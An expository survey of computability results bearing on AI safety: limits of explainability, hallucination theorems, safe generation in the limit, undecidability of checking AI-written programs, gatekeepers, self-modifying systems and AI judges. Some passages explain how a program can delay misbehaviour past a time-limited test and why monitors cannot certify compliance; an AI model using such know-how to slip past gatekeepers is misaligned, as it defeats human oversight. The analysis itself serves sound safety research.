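Nobody can work out these numbers for a real chat model, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first text with a complexity of at least a million bits, which contradicts that text's high complexity. Compression software such as gzip gives an upper limit on a reply's complexity, but the theorem needs a lower limit. Grünwald and Vitányi show that any sound system of mathematical proof can prove only finitely many texts to be random, meaning that no description of the text is much shorter than the text itself.

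Suzuki and Wang accept that their measure of complexity is practically impossible to calculate. They instead hypothesise that no short program can do what large language models do. Their reason is that text generation didn't work well until those models arrived. That late success is reasonable evidence that such a short program is hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exists.

### Approximate and partial explanations

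Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and advise institutions to design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. The advice is sensible, but it goes further than the theorem. They prove that length, performance and complete faithfulness conflict when replies are complex, but they only hypothesize that real tasks are complex enough for this to apply. The theorem also doesn't address how much a regulator or a hospital needs to know about a system.

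Complete faithfulness is also a strict standard, since an error in the fiftieth decimal place of one probability violates it. Suzuki and Wang leave less faithful explanations to future work, but their theorem also limits how short those can be. An explanation that describes a slightly wrong distribution Q′ is a completely faithful explanation of Q′, so the inequality applies with Q′ in place of Q. If Q′ gives a reply at least half the probability that Q does, the log perplexity rises by at most 1 bit and the required length falls by at most about 1 bit. The lower bound on length is therefore nearly the same for an explanation that predicts the replies nearly as well as the system does.

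Small absolute errors are much easier to achieve. A reply with a log perplexity of 2,000 bits has a probability of about 10<sup>−602</sup>, so an explanation that assigns it probability zero is correct to 600 decimal places but uninformative.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an AI system as any function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as an interpretable function that approximates it. An explanation with no error is exactly as complex as the system, because the two are the same function. Unlike Suzuki and Wang's theorem, this result doesn't establish how complex a good system has to be. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only needs to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

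Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error, and the difference matters for safety. For the toy program Trap, the short explanation "prints the number it receives" is right for nine inputs out of ten but wrong for 10, the only input on which Trap prints the forbidden 0.

A partial explanation can instead be true for every input but leave things out, such as "Trap never prints a number above 10". Such statements can be short even for very complex systems. If a product filters every digit out of a language model's replies before showing them, the statement "this product never shows a digit" has a short proof that involves only the filter, whatever the model's weights are. The theorem sets no minimum length for this statement because it is true of many different systems, so it isn't a completely faithful explanation of any of them. Without a filter, a short proof of a safety property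 has to use facts about the model itself, and researchers can sometimes construct one from partial knowledge of how a network works.

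## Must every language model produce some false or forbidden outputs?

The answer depends on how we define a language model and success. If a language model is any computable function from prompts to replies, a short proof shows that for some set of correct answers, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts. A model can still be wrong so rarely that its users hardly ever notice. If the system instead learns from examples of acceptable text, it can always reach a point after which everything new it writes is acceptable, but it often can't determine when it has reached that point. If some of the text is also harmful, reaching that point can be impossible.

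### A set of answers that defeats every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a language model as a computable function that returns a reply to every prompt. It compares the model with a ground truth, a function that gives the one correct reply to each prompt. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one prompt incorrectly.

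Their proof is a diagonal argument, which builds a ground truth out of the models' own replies. Suppose replies are positive whole numbers and someone has listed the models and the prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct reply | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The correct reply to prompt 1 is the smallest number that model 1 doesn't give. The correct reply to prompt 2 is the smallest number that neither of the first two models gives, and so on. Model k is therefore wrong on prompt k and every later prompt, though it may be right on earlier ones, as model 3 is on prompt 2. The models can also be successive versions of one model during training, so more training doesn't eliminate these errors.

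A program can calculate this ground truth if it can list the models. For example, it can list all models that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time is at most some fixed power of the prompt's length. According to Xu and colleagues, these include every language model proposed so far. All of these models therefore make errors on the same computable ground truth, although the slower program that calculates it makes none.

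Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use every computable function as a row. Under a single map of acceptable replies, every model that anyone could build then gives some unacceptable reply. No program can calculate this map, because that program would be one of the rows and its output would have to contradict the map it calculates. Some real questions have uncomputable answers, such as whether a given program ever stops, but "What is the capital of France?" isn't one of them. If some program can calculate the answers to a set of questions, that program is a language model that never hallucinates about them.

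Both papers consider deterministic models, but the argument also works for systems with an output distribution Q. For any prompt, a system can assign a probability of 1% or more to at most 100 replies, so there is some reply to which each of the first k systems assigns less than 1%. If, for every k, the correct reply to prompt k is such a reply, then each system is more than 99% likely to be wrong on each prompt from some point onwards.

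The result depends on counting a refusal as an error. In the table, each prompt has exactly one acceptable reply. Suzuki and colleagues' definition allows several, and if "I don't know" is always one of them, a model that always gives that reply never hallucinates. So the theorem shows that no model can give the required answer every time if the required answers are hard enough, not that every model must state falsehoods.

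### Wrong on infinitely many prompts, but rarely wrong

Suzuki and colleagues also measure success by the hallucination probability, the chance that a model's reply to a randomly drawn prompt is unacceptable. They prove that one training method can make this probability arbitrarily small for any distribution of prompts and any choice of acceptable replies, as long as each prompt has at least one.

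The training prompts must be independent draws from the distribution that the model will face in use, the replies must all be acceptable, and there must be enough examples. The number needed depends on the distribution. A developer who knows how quickly long prompts become rare can calculate a sufficient number in advance, but without any knowledge of the distribution, the developer can't tell whether there are enough examples.

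The method is rote memorisation. The model stores every example, repeats the stored reply to any stored prompt, and returns an empty text for any other prompt. With enough examples, users hardly ever send a prompt it hasn't stored. Its errors are all blank replies, so none of them is a false statement.

This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny probability. Suppose users send prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 prompts and wrong about all the others fails on infinitely many prompts, but only about once in a million uses.

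The guarantee can require a very large number of training examples. Suppose prompts consist of 26 letters and spaces, and at least 99.5% of them have no more than 20 characters. By the formula in the proof, being 99% sure that the hallucination probability is below 1% requires more than 10<sup>34</sup> examples. A better training method doesn't help much without further assumptions, because if any map of acceptable replies is possible, you can't infer the answer to one question from the answer to another. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for every training method and every number of examples, there is a map and a distribution for which the model is wrong at least half the time on average.

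The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Xu and colleagues' theorem as a reason to manage hallucination instead of trying to eliminate it, and to use external aids such as document retrieval. But a model that searches a fixed database is also a computable function, so the diagonal argument applies to it too. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit that the diagonal argument establishes. That seems right, but their theorem doesn't provide a practical remedy, and they don't claim it does.

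A deployed chat model has a maximum input length, so it accepts only finitely many prompts and can't be wrong about infinitely many. Its users care how often it is wrong about the prompts they send, and how much harm the errors do. The positive theorem assumes that prompts come at random from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds one prompt that produces instructions for a weapon and sends it every day.

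### Learning a language from examples

One can also define the system as a learner that has to work out from examples which texts are acceptable. In 1967 Mark Gold described this as a game. A language is an infinite set of texts. An adversary picks a language from a list that the learner knows and shows its texts one at a time, in any order, eventually showing every one. After each text, the learner guesses which language it is, but gets no feedback. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on.

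Numbers can stand in for texts. Suppose the candidates are "all numbers except 1", "all numbers except 2" and so on. The learner can always guess that the smallest number it hasn't seen is the missing one. If the missing number is 5, this guess becomes correct once 1, 2, 3 and 4 have all appeared, and it stays correct from then on.

If "all numbers" is added as a candidate, no learner can identify every language in the family. The adversary holds back 1 and shows other numbers until the learner guesses "all numbers except 1". A learner that never guesses this fails, because it might be the right answer. The adversary then shows 1 and repeats the process with the smallest number that hasn't appeared yet, and so on. If this goes on for ever, every number appears, so the language is "all numbers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation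 and Identification in the Limit* (2026), identification is impossible even for the family of all regular languages, which simple pattern-matching programs can recognise.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set an easier goal. The learner only has to produce a text that belongs to the language and hasn't appeared yet. It generates in the limit if it always succeeds from some point on. In the enlarged number family, it can name the number after the largest one it has seen. If no number is missing, it is never wrong. If 5 is missing, it is wrong whenever the largest number so far is 4, but it makes no more mistakes once a number above 5 has appeared.

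Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every list of candidates. Their algorithm, in *Language Generation in the Limit*, discards each candidate that lacks a text already seen. A remaining candidate is critical if it is contained in every remaining candidate earlier in the list. The algorithm takes its new text from the last critical candidate it has found.

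Suppose the true language is seventh in the list. The examples eventually rule out any of the first six that doesn't contain the whole true language. The true language is then critical, and every later critical candidate is a subset of it, so any text from the last critical candidate belongs to the true language. The algorithm can't compare infinite sets directly, so it compares the candidates on a finite set of texts and adds more texts as needed.

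The definition in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explicitly allows the learner to use only part of the language. A learner of English could succeed by writing nothing but new weather reports.

### Adding a harmful language

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown language, H, which consists of harmful texts and may overlap with the target language, K. The adversary shows the learner texts from both languages, each labeled with the language it comes from. A text in both may be labeled K at first and H only much later. From some point on, the learner must produce only new texts that are in K but not in H. If there are only finitely many such texts, or none, the learner must eventually output a special refusal symbol every time.

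They first prove that no learner can always identify the safe part of K. The harmful examples help rule out some texts, but other texts belong to neither language and never appear among the examples.

They then argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Given two candidate languages, a learner could ask a safe generator for texts that are in the first but not the second. A refusal would indicate that the second contains the first. The learner could then sort the candidates so that each comes before any larger one that contains it, and guess the first that fits the examples. This argument has a gap, because it assumes that the examples eventually rule out every candidate smaller than the true language. There may be infinitely many of these, and an adversary can keep leading the learner back to one that still fits.

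Anastasopoulos and colleagues also prove the impossibility without that argument, by constructing an adversary directly. For example, let K be all numbers, and let H be either all numbers or the even numbers plus the first few odd ones. The adversary begins by showing the even numbers and 1 as harmful. If that is all of H, then 3, 5, 7 and so on are safe, so the learner must at some point name a new one of them. The adversary then shows 3 as harmful and continues with the even numbers until the learner names another odd number, after which it shows 5. If this goes on forever, every number is harmful, so the learner should have started refusing at some point, but it keeps naming numbers.

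The only difficulty in this family is deciding when to refuse. A learner that always outputs a new odd number larger than every harmful one seen so far succeeds in every case except the one where nothing is safe.

When the learner is also uncertain about K, it can fail even though safe texts never run out. Suppose the multiples of 4 are harmful, the other even numbers look safe, and only a few odd numbers, all of which the learner has seen, seem to belong to K. Whenever the learner names a new even number that looks safe, the adversary shows another even number as harmful and another odd number as a member of K. In the end, every even number is harmful and every odd number is safe, but the learner has named even numbers infinitely often.

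Safe generation becomes possible again if every candidate for K has infinitely many texts outside every candidate for H. The learner makes a guess at K that eventually lies inside the true K, and a guess at H that eventually contains the true H. Any text in the first guess but not the second is then safe, and the condition guarantees that such texts never run out. Safe generation is also possible if K and H have only finitely many texts in common. The adversary must eventually show all of these shared texts, and after that no new text in K can be harmful.

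Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that the task can be intractable under a very broad definition of harm but achievable under a narrow one. Their easy example is a harmful language consisting of all texts that contain the word "bomb". A developer can write that rule down and block every text that breaks it. A rule against advice that would help someone hurt themselves is much harder to write down, so a developer has to rely on examples, and these results apply to that situation.

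### Knowing when the output has become correct

"Eventually" in these theorems means after some finite number of examples, with no limit on how many. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that the number can depend on both the language and the order of the examples. Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite a result from *Language Generation* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) that the number may exceed any computable bound, even for simple families of languages.

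A long record of success also doesn't prove that a learner will make no mistakes later. Suppose the missing number is one trillion and the adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner that names the next number is right almost a trillion times in a row before it makes its first mistake.

*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies when a learner can tell that it has become correct. The learner outputs an infinite set of texts to generate from and a yes-or-no certificate. The certificate must be sound, meaning that it is yes only if the set lies inside every candidate that fits the examples so far. It must also become yes at some point, whichever candidate is the true one.

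They prove that this is possible exactly when each candidate contains a finite set of texts such that all the candidates containing that set have infinitely many texts in common. The learner waits until the candidates that still fit the examples share infinitely many texts, and then generates from those shared texts.

Mansouri and colleagues place this requirement in a strict ranking, from hardest to easiest:

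| Kind of generation | What the learner must achieve | A family that allows this kind but not the harder ones |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | correct output after a number of examples fixed in advance | (hardest kind) |
| Certifiable | correct output and a sound certificate, eventually | language i has the first i even numbers and infinitely many odd numbers that no other language has |
| Stable | one correct set of outputs that eventually stops changing | all numbers except i |
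| In the limit | correct output from some point on | all numbers except i, plus "all numbers" |

In the certifiable family, the first odd number reveals the language, so the learner can issue its certificate immediately. But the adversary can show i even numbers first, so no fixed number of examples is always enough. In the family "all numbers except i", the learner eventually settles on the right set but can never certify it, because any number it hasn't seen might be the missing one. If "all numbers" is also a candidate, the learner can't settle, because the adversary can hold back a number from the learner's set until the learner drops that number, then show it and hold back another.

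Mansouri and colleagues also let the learner ask, once per round, whether a given text belongs to the language. If exactly one number is missing, the learner can ask about 1, 2, 3 and so on until it gets a "no", and then certify its output. But if the true language is "all numbers", it never gets a "no", and no finite number of questions rules out a missing number. Testers who try to provoke a chat model into breaking a rule face a similar asymmetry, since one violation proves that the model can break the rule, but any number of passed tests may not prove that it never will.

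A "yes" certificate guarantees nothing if the true language isn't on the list of candidates. For a chat model, the language would be the set of all acceptable replies, and nobody has a list that is sure to include it. Mansouri and colleagues also do not address whether any program can compute the learner's output or its certificate.

For most families, either no certificate exists or nobody knows whether one does. In those cases, "eventually correct" is a very weak guarantee for a product. A developer stops training after finitely many examples and releases the model with fixed weights. If the model isn't correct by then, it won't become correct without more training. Generation in the limit doesn't restrict what a learner produces before it becomes correct, so a chat model could satisfy the theorem and still give harmful replies for as long as anyone uses it.

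## Can safety be decided when the system may be any program?

A developer can check each system before it runs and block the unsafe ones, instead of waiting for a model to learn what is acceptable. If the system may be any program, no checker can do this correctly every time. A chat model with a maximum reply length always stops, so it isn't the hardest case, but the code it writes may be any program. Pérez-Acle studies the case where an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run.

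### The halting problem

Suppose a checker D takes the text of any program and an input, and always correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". Someone could then write a program G that takes a program's text and does the following:

1. It uses D to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
2. If D answers "stops", G runs forever.
3. If D answers "runs forever", G stops.

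When G runs on its own text, it runs forever if D answers that it stops, and stops if D answers that it runs forever. D is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. The proof puts no limit on D's speed, memory or method. Random guesses don't help either, because an ordinary program could replace any coin-flipping checker that was right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. It would try longer and longer sequences of flips until one answer had a total probability above 1/2, and that answer would be correct.

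Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else, though it may run forever on non-members. The set of programs that stop is therefore confirmable. The set of programs that run forever is not, because if it were, one could solve the halting problem by running both procedures side by side until one of them accepted.

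### From stopping to misbehaving

Given any program M and input w, we can build a new program that simulates M on w, without letting the simulation affect anything outside it, and performs the forbidden operation if the simulation ends. This new program is safe exactly when M never stops on w. A checker that could decide, for every program, whether it ever performs the forbidden operation would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

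Pérez-Acle takes this construction from *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021), an early application of computability theory to AI. The construction proves less than that paper's title suggests. It rules out predicting, for every program, whether the program will do harm, but a monitor could still block the forbidden operation when a program attempts it, because blocking requires no prediction. The monitor would have to recognise the operation, though, and "harm" is much harder to recognise than one named instruction.

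Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every non-trivial behavioural property of programs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The proof uses a silent program, which runs forever and outputs nothing. Suppose the silent program has the property and some other program q lacks it. We can build a program that silently simulates M on w and, if the simulation ends, behaves exactly like q. This program has the property exactly when M never stops on w, so deciding the property would again solve the halting problem. If the silent program lacks the property, the same argument works with the answers swapped.

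The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. We can check whether a program contains the forbidden instruction by reading its text. In Pérez-Acle's setting this check is sound, because a program without the instruction can't perform the operation. But it is incomplete, because it rejects harmless programs that contain the instruction only in a line that never runs.

### Why violations are easier to confirm than compliance

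Even when a question is undecidable, a checker might still confirm every case where the answer is yes, or every case where it is no. Pérez-Acle asks when this is possible for three rules. The safety rule forbids one operation. The confidentiality rule requires a program given a secret value, either 0 or 1, to publish the same sequence of values in both cases. The response rule requires a program to answer every input but sets no deadline.

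| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | yes | no |
| Confidentiality | no | no |
| Response | no | no |

We can confirm that a program violates the safety rule by running it until it performs the forbidden operation. The number of steps this takes is a certificate, since anyone can repeat the run and check. No procedure can confirm compliance for every compliant program, because the program built around M complies exactly when M never stops.

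Compliance with the confidentiality rule raises the same difficulty. A program that simulates M and publishes the secret if the simulation ends is compliant exactly when M never stops. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as a program that publishes 0 for one secret and 1 for the other. But a program can also leak the secret by publishing nothing. Suppose a program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, and otherwise simulates M and publishes 0 only when the simulation ends. If M stops, the report is a single 0 for either secret, and nothing leaks. If M never stops, the report for secret 1 stays empty, which reveals the secret, but an observer can never be sure that the report will stay empty.

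A program can ignore its input, simulate M and answer when the simulation ends. It breaks the response rule exactly when M never stops, so violations aren't confirmable. To show that compliance isn't confirmable either, Pérez-Acle uses a program that receives a number n and simulates M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the program runs forever, and otherwise it answers 0. If M stops after a million steps, the program answers every number below a million and no others. If M never stops, the program answers every number, which nobody can confirm by testing one number after another.

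Pérez-Acle also proves that compliance with a rule about visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a program can list finite records of behaviour such that every compliant program eventually produces one of them and every program that produces one is compliant. "Performed the forbidden operation" is confirmable, because nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never performed it" is not confirmable, because the next step might be the violation, and neither is "answers every input", because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

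He therefore advises rule writers to require visible actions, such as calling an audit function on a particular input or publishing a signed statement before the program acts. Compliance with such a rule can be confirmed. But a program can call the audit function and then delete every file, so the advice makes a rule easier to certify without making it describe safety any better.

### Goldbach's conjecture and the program that no rulebook covers

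These proofs use an unspecified program M, but Pérez-Acle also gives a short program that is not known to be safe or unsafe. It checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify that the program is safe.

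Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and never performed the forbidden operation. He also ran a similar program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the test detected the violation at step 1,001.

The Goldbach program shows that certifying a program can be difficult, not that it is impossible. If someone proves the conjecture, a gatekeeper can use the proof to certify the program. Undecidability means only that no single procedure can decide safety for every program.

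A different construction shows that any sound rulebook fails to approve some safe program. Suppose a gatekeeper approves a program only when it comes with a certificate of safety that a machine can check, and that the rulebook for certificates is sound, meaning that only safe programs can be approved. Let q be a program that searches all possible certificates for one that approves q itself, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. (A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, lets a program refer to its own code.) If such a certificate existed, q would find it and perform the forbidden operation, so the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q, which means that q is safe but never approved.

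The program q needs little code beyond the code that checks certificates. Pérez-Acle built q for four sound checkers of 64 to 409 characters, adding fewer than 950 characters each time. None of the checkers approved its q, and none of the four programs misbehaved in 100,000 steps. Adding q to the rulebook as a special case doesn't complete it, because the enlarged rulebook has a q of its own. Every sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them all as special cases would make it complete.

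### What can a gatekeeper still guarantee?

A gatekeeper may not need to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs it must admit from those it may admit. By his admission theorem, a gatekeeper can always reach a verdict, admitting every required program and no unsafe one, exactly when some decidable set contains all the required programs and no unsafe ones. If the gatekeeper need not reach a verdict on programs it doesn't admit, a confirmable set is enough.

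The proof takes only a few lines because the set of programs that a gatekeeper admits is the set that the theorem requires. With the theorem, a designer can ask which programs users need, which is a more useful question than how to recognise all safe programs. Pérez-Acle's smallest example is a service that must admit only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these programs by their form, and they all obey the three rules.

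Practical tools work in a similar way. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extensions inside an operating system's kernel, admits only extensions it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof of its own safety, which the gatekeeper only has to check. Both methods reject some safe programs. A gatekeeper that must reject every unsafe program cannot also admit every safe program that users might submit.

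How often a sound check fails to classify a program correctly depends on the check and the programs. In Pérez-Acle's smallest models, which have three states, a rule that rejects every model containing the forbidden operation accepts 71.9% of the safe ones. With five states, it accepts only 47.3%. He also tested more careful methods on the 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in his simple programming language. They classified 98.2% as safe or unsafe, with no errors. For confidentiality, they classified only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification he could establish.

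### How often do random programs defeat a test?

Simulations can't prove or refute a theorem about all programs, but they can measure how often a simple test fails. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each one for a limited number of steps and permitted it if it hadn't broken the rule by then. He counted only programs whose correct answer could be established without relying on the time limit, because the program stopped, repeated an earlier state, had a sound certificate, or had a text that settled the matter.

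Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and their median first violation came between steps 2 and 6 at every program length. With a limit of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For the longest programs, raising the limit to 16 steps reduced the share missed to 2.9%, and 32 steps reduced it to 0.2%. With 64 steps, the test missed two unsafe programs in total, and with 128 or more it missed none.

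However long the confidentiality test ran beyond 64 steps, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. With a limit of 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of these published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was always longer than the other when the test ended. The test made no mistakes on the 305,340 compliant programs that stopped within the limit for both secrets.

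The low error rates for safety are encouraging, but they may understate the true rates even for random programs. Pérez-Acle left out the programs that none of his methods could classify, and those are probably harder than average. Code from an AI assistant also isn't a random sequence of instructions, and a malicious programmer can easily delay the misbehavior. A program that counts down from one million before misbehaving would first break the rule at step 2,000,003, so it would pass a test of two million steps.

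### Does safety survive when a system rewrites itself?

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as an update rule, a computable function that turns each program into its next version. He asks whether an algorithm can decide which programs keep their safety status, meaning that the old and new versions are both safe or both unsafe.

He proves that no algorithm can decide whether a program keeps its safety status after an update, under three conditions. First, the new version's behaviour must depend only on the old version's behaviour, not on how its code is written. Second, the program that never answers anything must count as unsafe both before and after the update. Third, the update must make at least one safe program unsafe. Under these conditions, keeping its safety status is a non-trivial property of the old program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

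Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can decide whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. This doesn't follow. In his own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. The theorem applies to this update, but every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about all of them. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with.

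The stronger conclusion holds for some other update rules. For example, suppose a program is safe if it answers input 0, and the updated version handles every input the way the old version handled input 1. Suppose also that the old version answers input 0 immediately, but on input 1 it simulates a machine M and answers only if the simulation ends. This program is clearly safe before the update. It stays safe afterward exactly when M halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

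He also goes too far in concluding that persistent certification is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, because some update rules never make a safe program unsafe. Suppose "safe" means that a program never shows a digit, and each update can change anything in the program except a final filter that removes digits. The program's behaviour may change forever and the guarantee still holds. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because it requires an update that can destroy safety. The result is therefore a reason to restrict how a system may rewrite itself.

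### What if the AI is the judge?

In all of these results, someone has to judge the AI or its code. In Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning are incompatible, the AI instead judges other programs. An earlier version of the paper called accuracy "safety" and human-level reasoning "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which made its claim sound broader.

Under these definitions, a system is inaccurate if it has even a tiny probability of giving a wrong answer. Trust in a system can come from a proof, a good record or a mistake. A system has human-level reasoning only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

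In the simplest version of the proof, the AI system A judges whether programs always stop, and A always answers or abstains in finite time. Suppose a program runs A on the program's own code. If A answers "always stops", the program runs forever. Otherwise, the program stops immediately. If A is accurate, it can't answer "always stops", since that answer would be false. So A gives another answer or abstains, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this argument that the program always stops, even though A can't give that answer.

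Panigrahy and Sharan also cover systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. In that version, the self-referring program receives another program and a supposed step-by-step record of A judging that program. It checks that A could take each step in the record, instead of running A. This check always ends because the record is finite, even if running A might not. If the steps are valid and the record ends with A judging that the other program always stops, the self-referring program runs that program on the same input and changes its output. If A could ever judge the self-referring program this way, a record of that judgment would exist. Given its own code and that record, the self-referring program would have to produce an output different from its own, which is impossible.

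They extend the result to planning problems and to the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state. The second case uses a program that enters a harmful state only if A judges it harmless. An accurate A can't make that judgment, so the program is harmless, and people who trust A can prove it. The program is nearly the same as Pérez-Acle's q. Anyone who knows that his gatekeeper's rulebook is sound can likewise see that q is safe, although the rulebook can't certify it. The theorem also requires that A itself never enters a harmful state, because otherwise any program that runs A would be harmful whatever A's verdict.

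### How much depends on the definition of human-level reasoning?

The result depends almost entirely on how human-level reasoning is defined. Under the theorem's definition, a system A lacks it if there is a single problem that a human can provably solve and A can't, even if A does better on every other problem anyone has ever posed. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. If human-level reasoning meant scoring at least as well as people on a fixed exam, the theorem wouldn't rule it out unless the exam contained a program built from A.

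The human's advantage also comes from the fact that the program's behavior depends on A's answer and not on the human's. A could work out, as a person can, that the program stops if A is accurate, but only A would make that answer false by giving it. Suppose a program could predict perfectly what a certain person would say about it, and ran forever if that person would say "it stops". That person could never correctly say so, but another person or an AI system could. By the same standard, that person would fall short of AI-level reasoning.

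Panigrahy and Sharan partly anticipate this. They say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose in an older argument, they aren't claiming that human insight exceeds that of any machine. They also answer the suggestion that developers could train a new version, A′, to recognise the program built from A. They reply that this works for that program, but someone can build another one from A′.

The human proof assumes that A is accurate. If that is false, the program may run forever and the human has proved nothing. If people are only 99.9% confident that A is accurate, they can only be about that confident that the program stops, which isn't a provably correct solution. So the theorem applies to people who treat A's accuracy as certain, and hardly anyone should treat a chat model that way.

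They also prove a version for calibrated systems, which shows that perfect accuracy isn't essential. A is calibrated if, whenever it answers "stops" with a probability p above 0, the program's actual probability of stopping is within 0.25 of p. The self-referring program now runs A on itself many times to estimate whether p is above 1/2. If it seems to be, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Unless p is exactly 1/2, this comparison is wrong at most 1% of the time.

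| How often A answers "stops" | How often the program stops | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| more than half the time | at most 1% | more than 25% |
| exactly half the time | at most 10% | at least 25% |
| sometimes, but less than half the time | at least 99% | less than 75% |
| never | at least 99% | no requirement on this answer |

If the two probabilities are equal, the comparison usually never ends, so the program rarely stops. Only the last row is consistent with calibration, so A never answers "stops" about a program that stops at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain, but their definition also lets A answer "does not stop" up to a quarter of the time, since that is within 0.25 of the truth.

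This is also stricter than the usual kind of calibration, which only has to hold on average. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast is 70%. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be approximately right about every program. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether a system could be calibrated on average over the programs that people give it and still match human reasoning.

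### A proof for one program

The main objection to applying these theorems to AI safety is that nobody needs to check all programs. Undecidability over all programs doesn't rule out a proof for one product, or for a large class of programs written to be easy to verify.

This objection is correct, and Pérez-Acle's admission theorem supports it. He also lists three conditions for applying his impossibility results to a real system. The submitted code must be in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must concern visible behaviour. Every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check.

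For any sound system of mathematical proof, there is a particular safe program q that cannot be proved safe in that system. This is because a machine can check whether a proof follows the rules, which makes the system a rulebook in Pérez-Acle's sense. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which every consistent system of rules for proving facts about whole numbers leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. But q does nothing except search for a proof about itself, so a gatekeeper that rejects it rejects nothing a user would want, and q can be proved safe in a stronger proof system.

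The theorems matter most when the gatekeeper doesn't choose the programs. An AI assistant with unrestricted access to a programming language can submit code that nobody designed to be verifiable, and a gatekeeper can't guarantee that it will approve every safe program and no unsafe ones. It can instead require the assistant to supply a proof with each program, as proof-carrying code does, and reject any program without a valid proof. Whether this is practical depends on how many useful programs the assistant can write in a provable form, which neither undecidability nor simulations on random instructions can determine.

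It is harder to write the assistant itself so that its safety can be proved. A programmer can avoid complicated loops or add comments that guide a verifier, but nobody writes the billions of weights in a chat model by hand.

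## Does the obstacle vanish if the system is finite or must halt?

Every real computer has finite memory, and a developer can make any program stop by setting a time limit. The halting problem concerns programs without such limits, so one response is to build the limits into the definition of an AI system, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) do in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary programs, and propose that developers build only systems certain to stop.

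Melo and colleagues use a judge as their specification. The judge is a program that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. They assume that someone has already written a judge that captures what people want.

### Building systems that always stop

A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always stops. If its inputs have L bits, a program can run the network and the judge on all 2<sup>L</sup> of them, so alignment is decidable. This takes about a million runs for 20 bits but about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 bits, and Melo and colleagues accept that the method is intractable.

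They offer two ways to avoid testing every input. One is to assemble systems from a finite set of parts already proved aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment. Halting is preserved in a similar way, since each layer of a network halts and so any finite stack of layers also halts, and nobody has to check the finished stack.

Other properties may be lost when parts are joined. Suppose the judge accepts any output that differs from the input. A part that flips every bit of its input always passes, but two of these parts in a row return the original input and always fail. So each property needs its own proof that joining parts preserves it. Melo and colleagues leave applying their approach to language models for future work.

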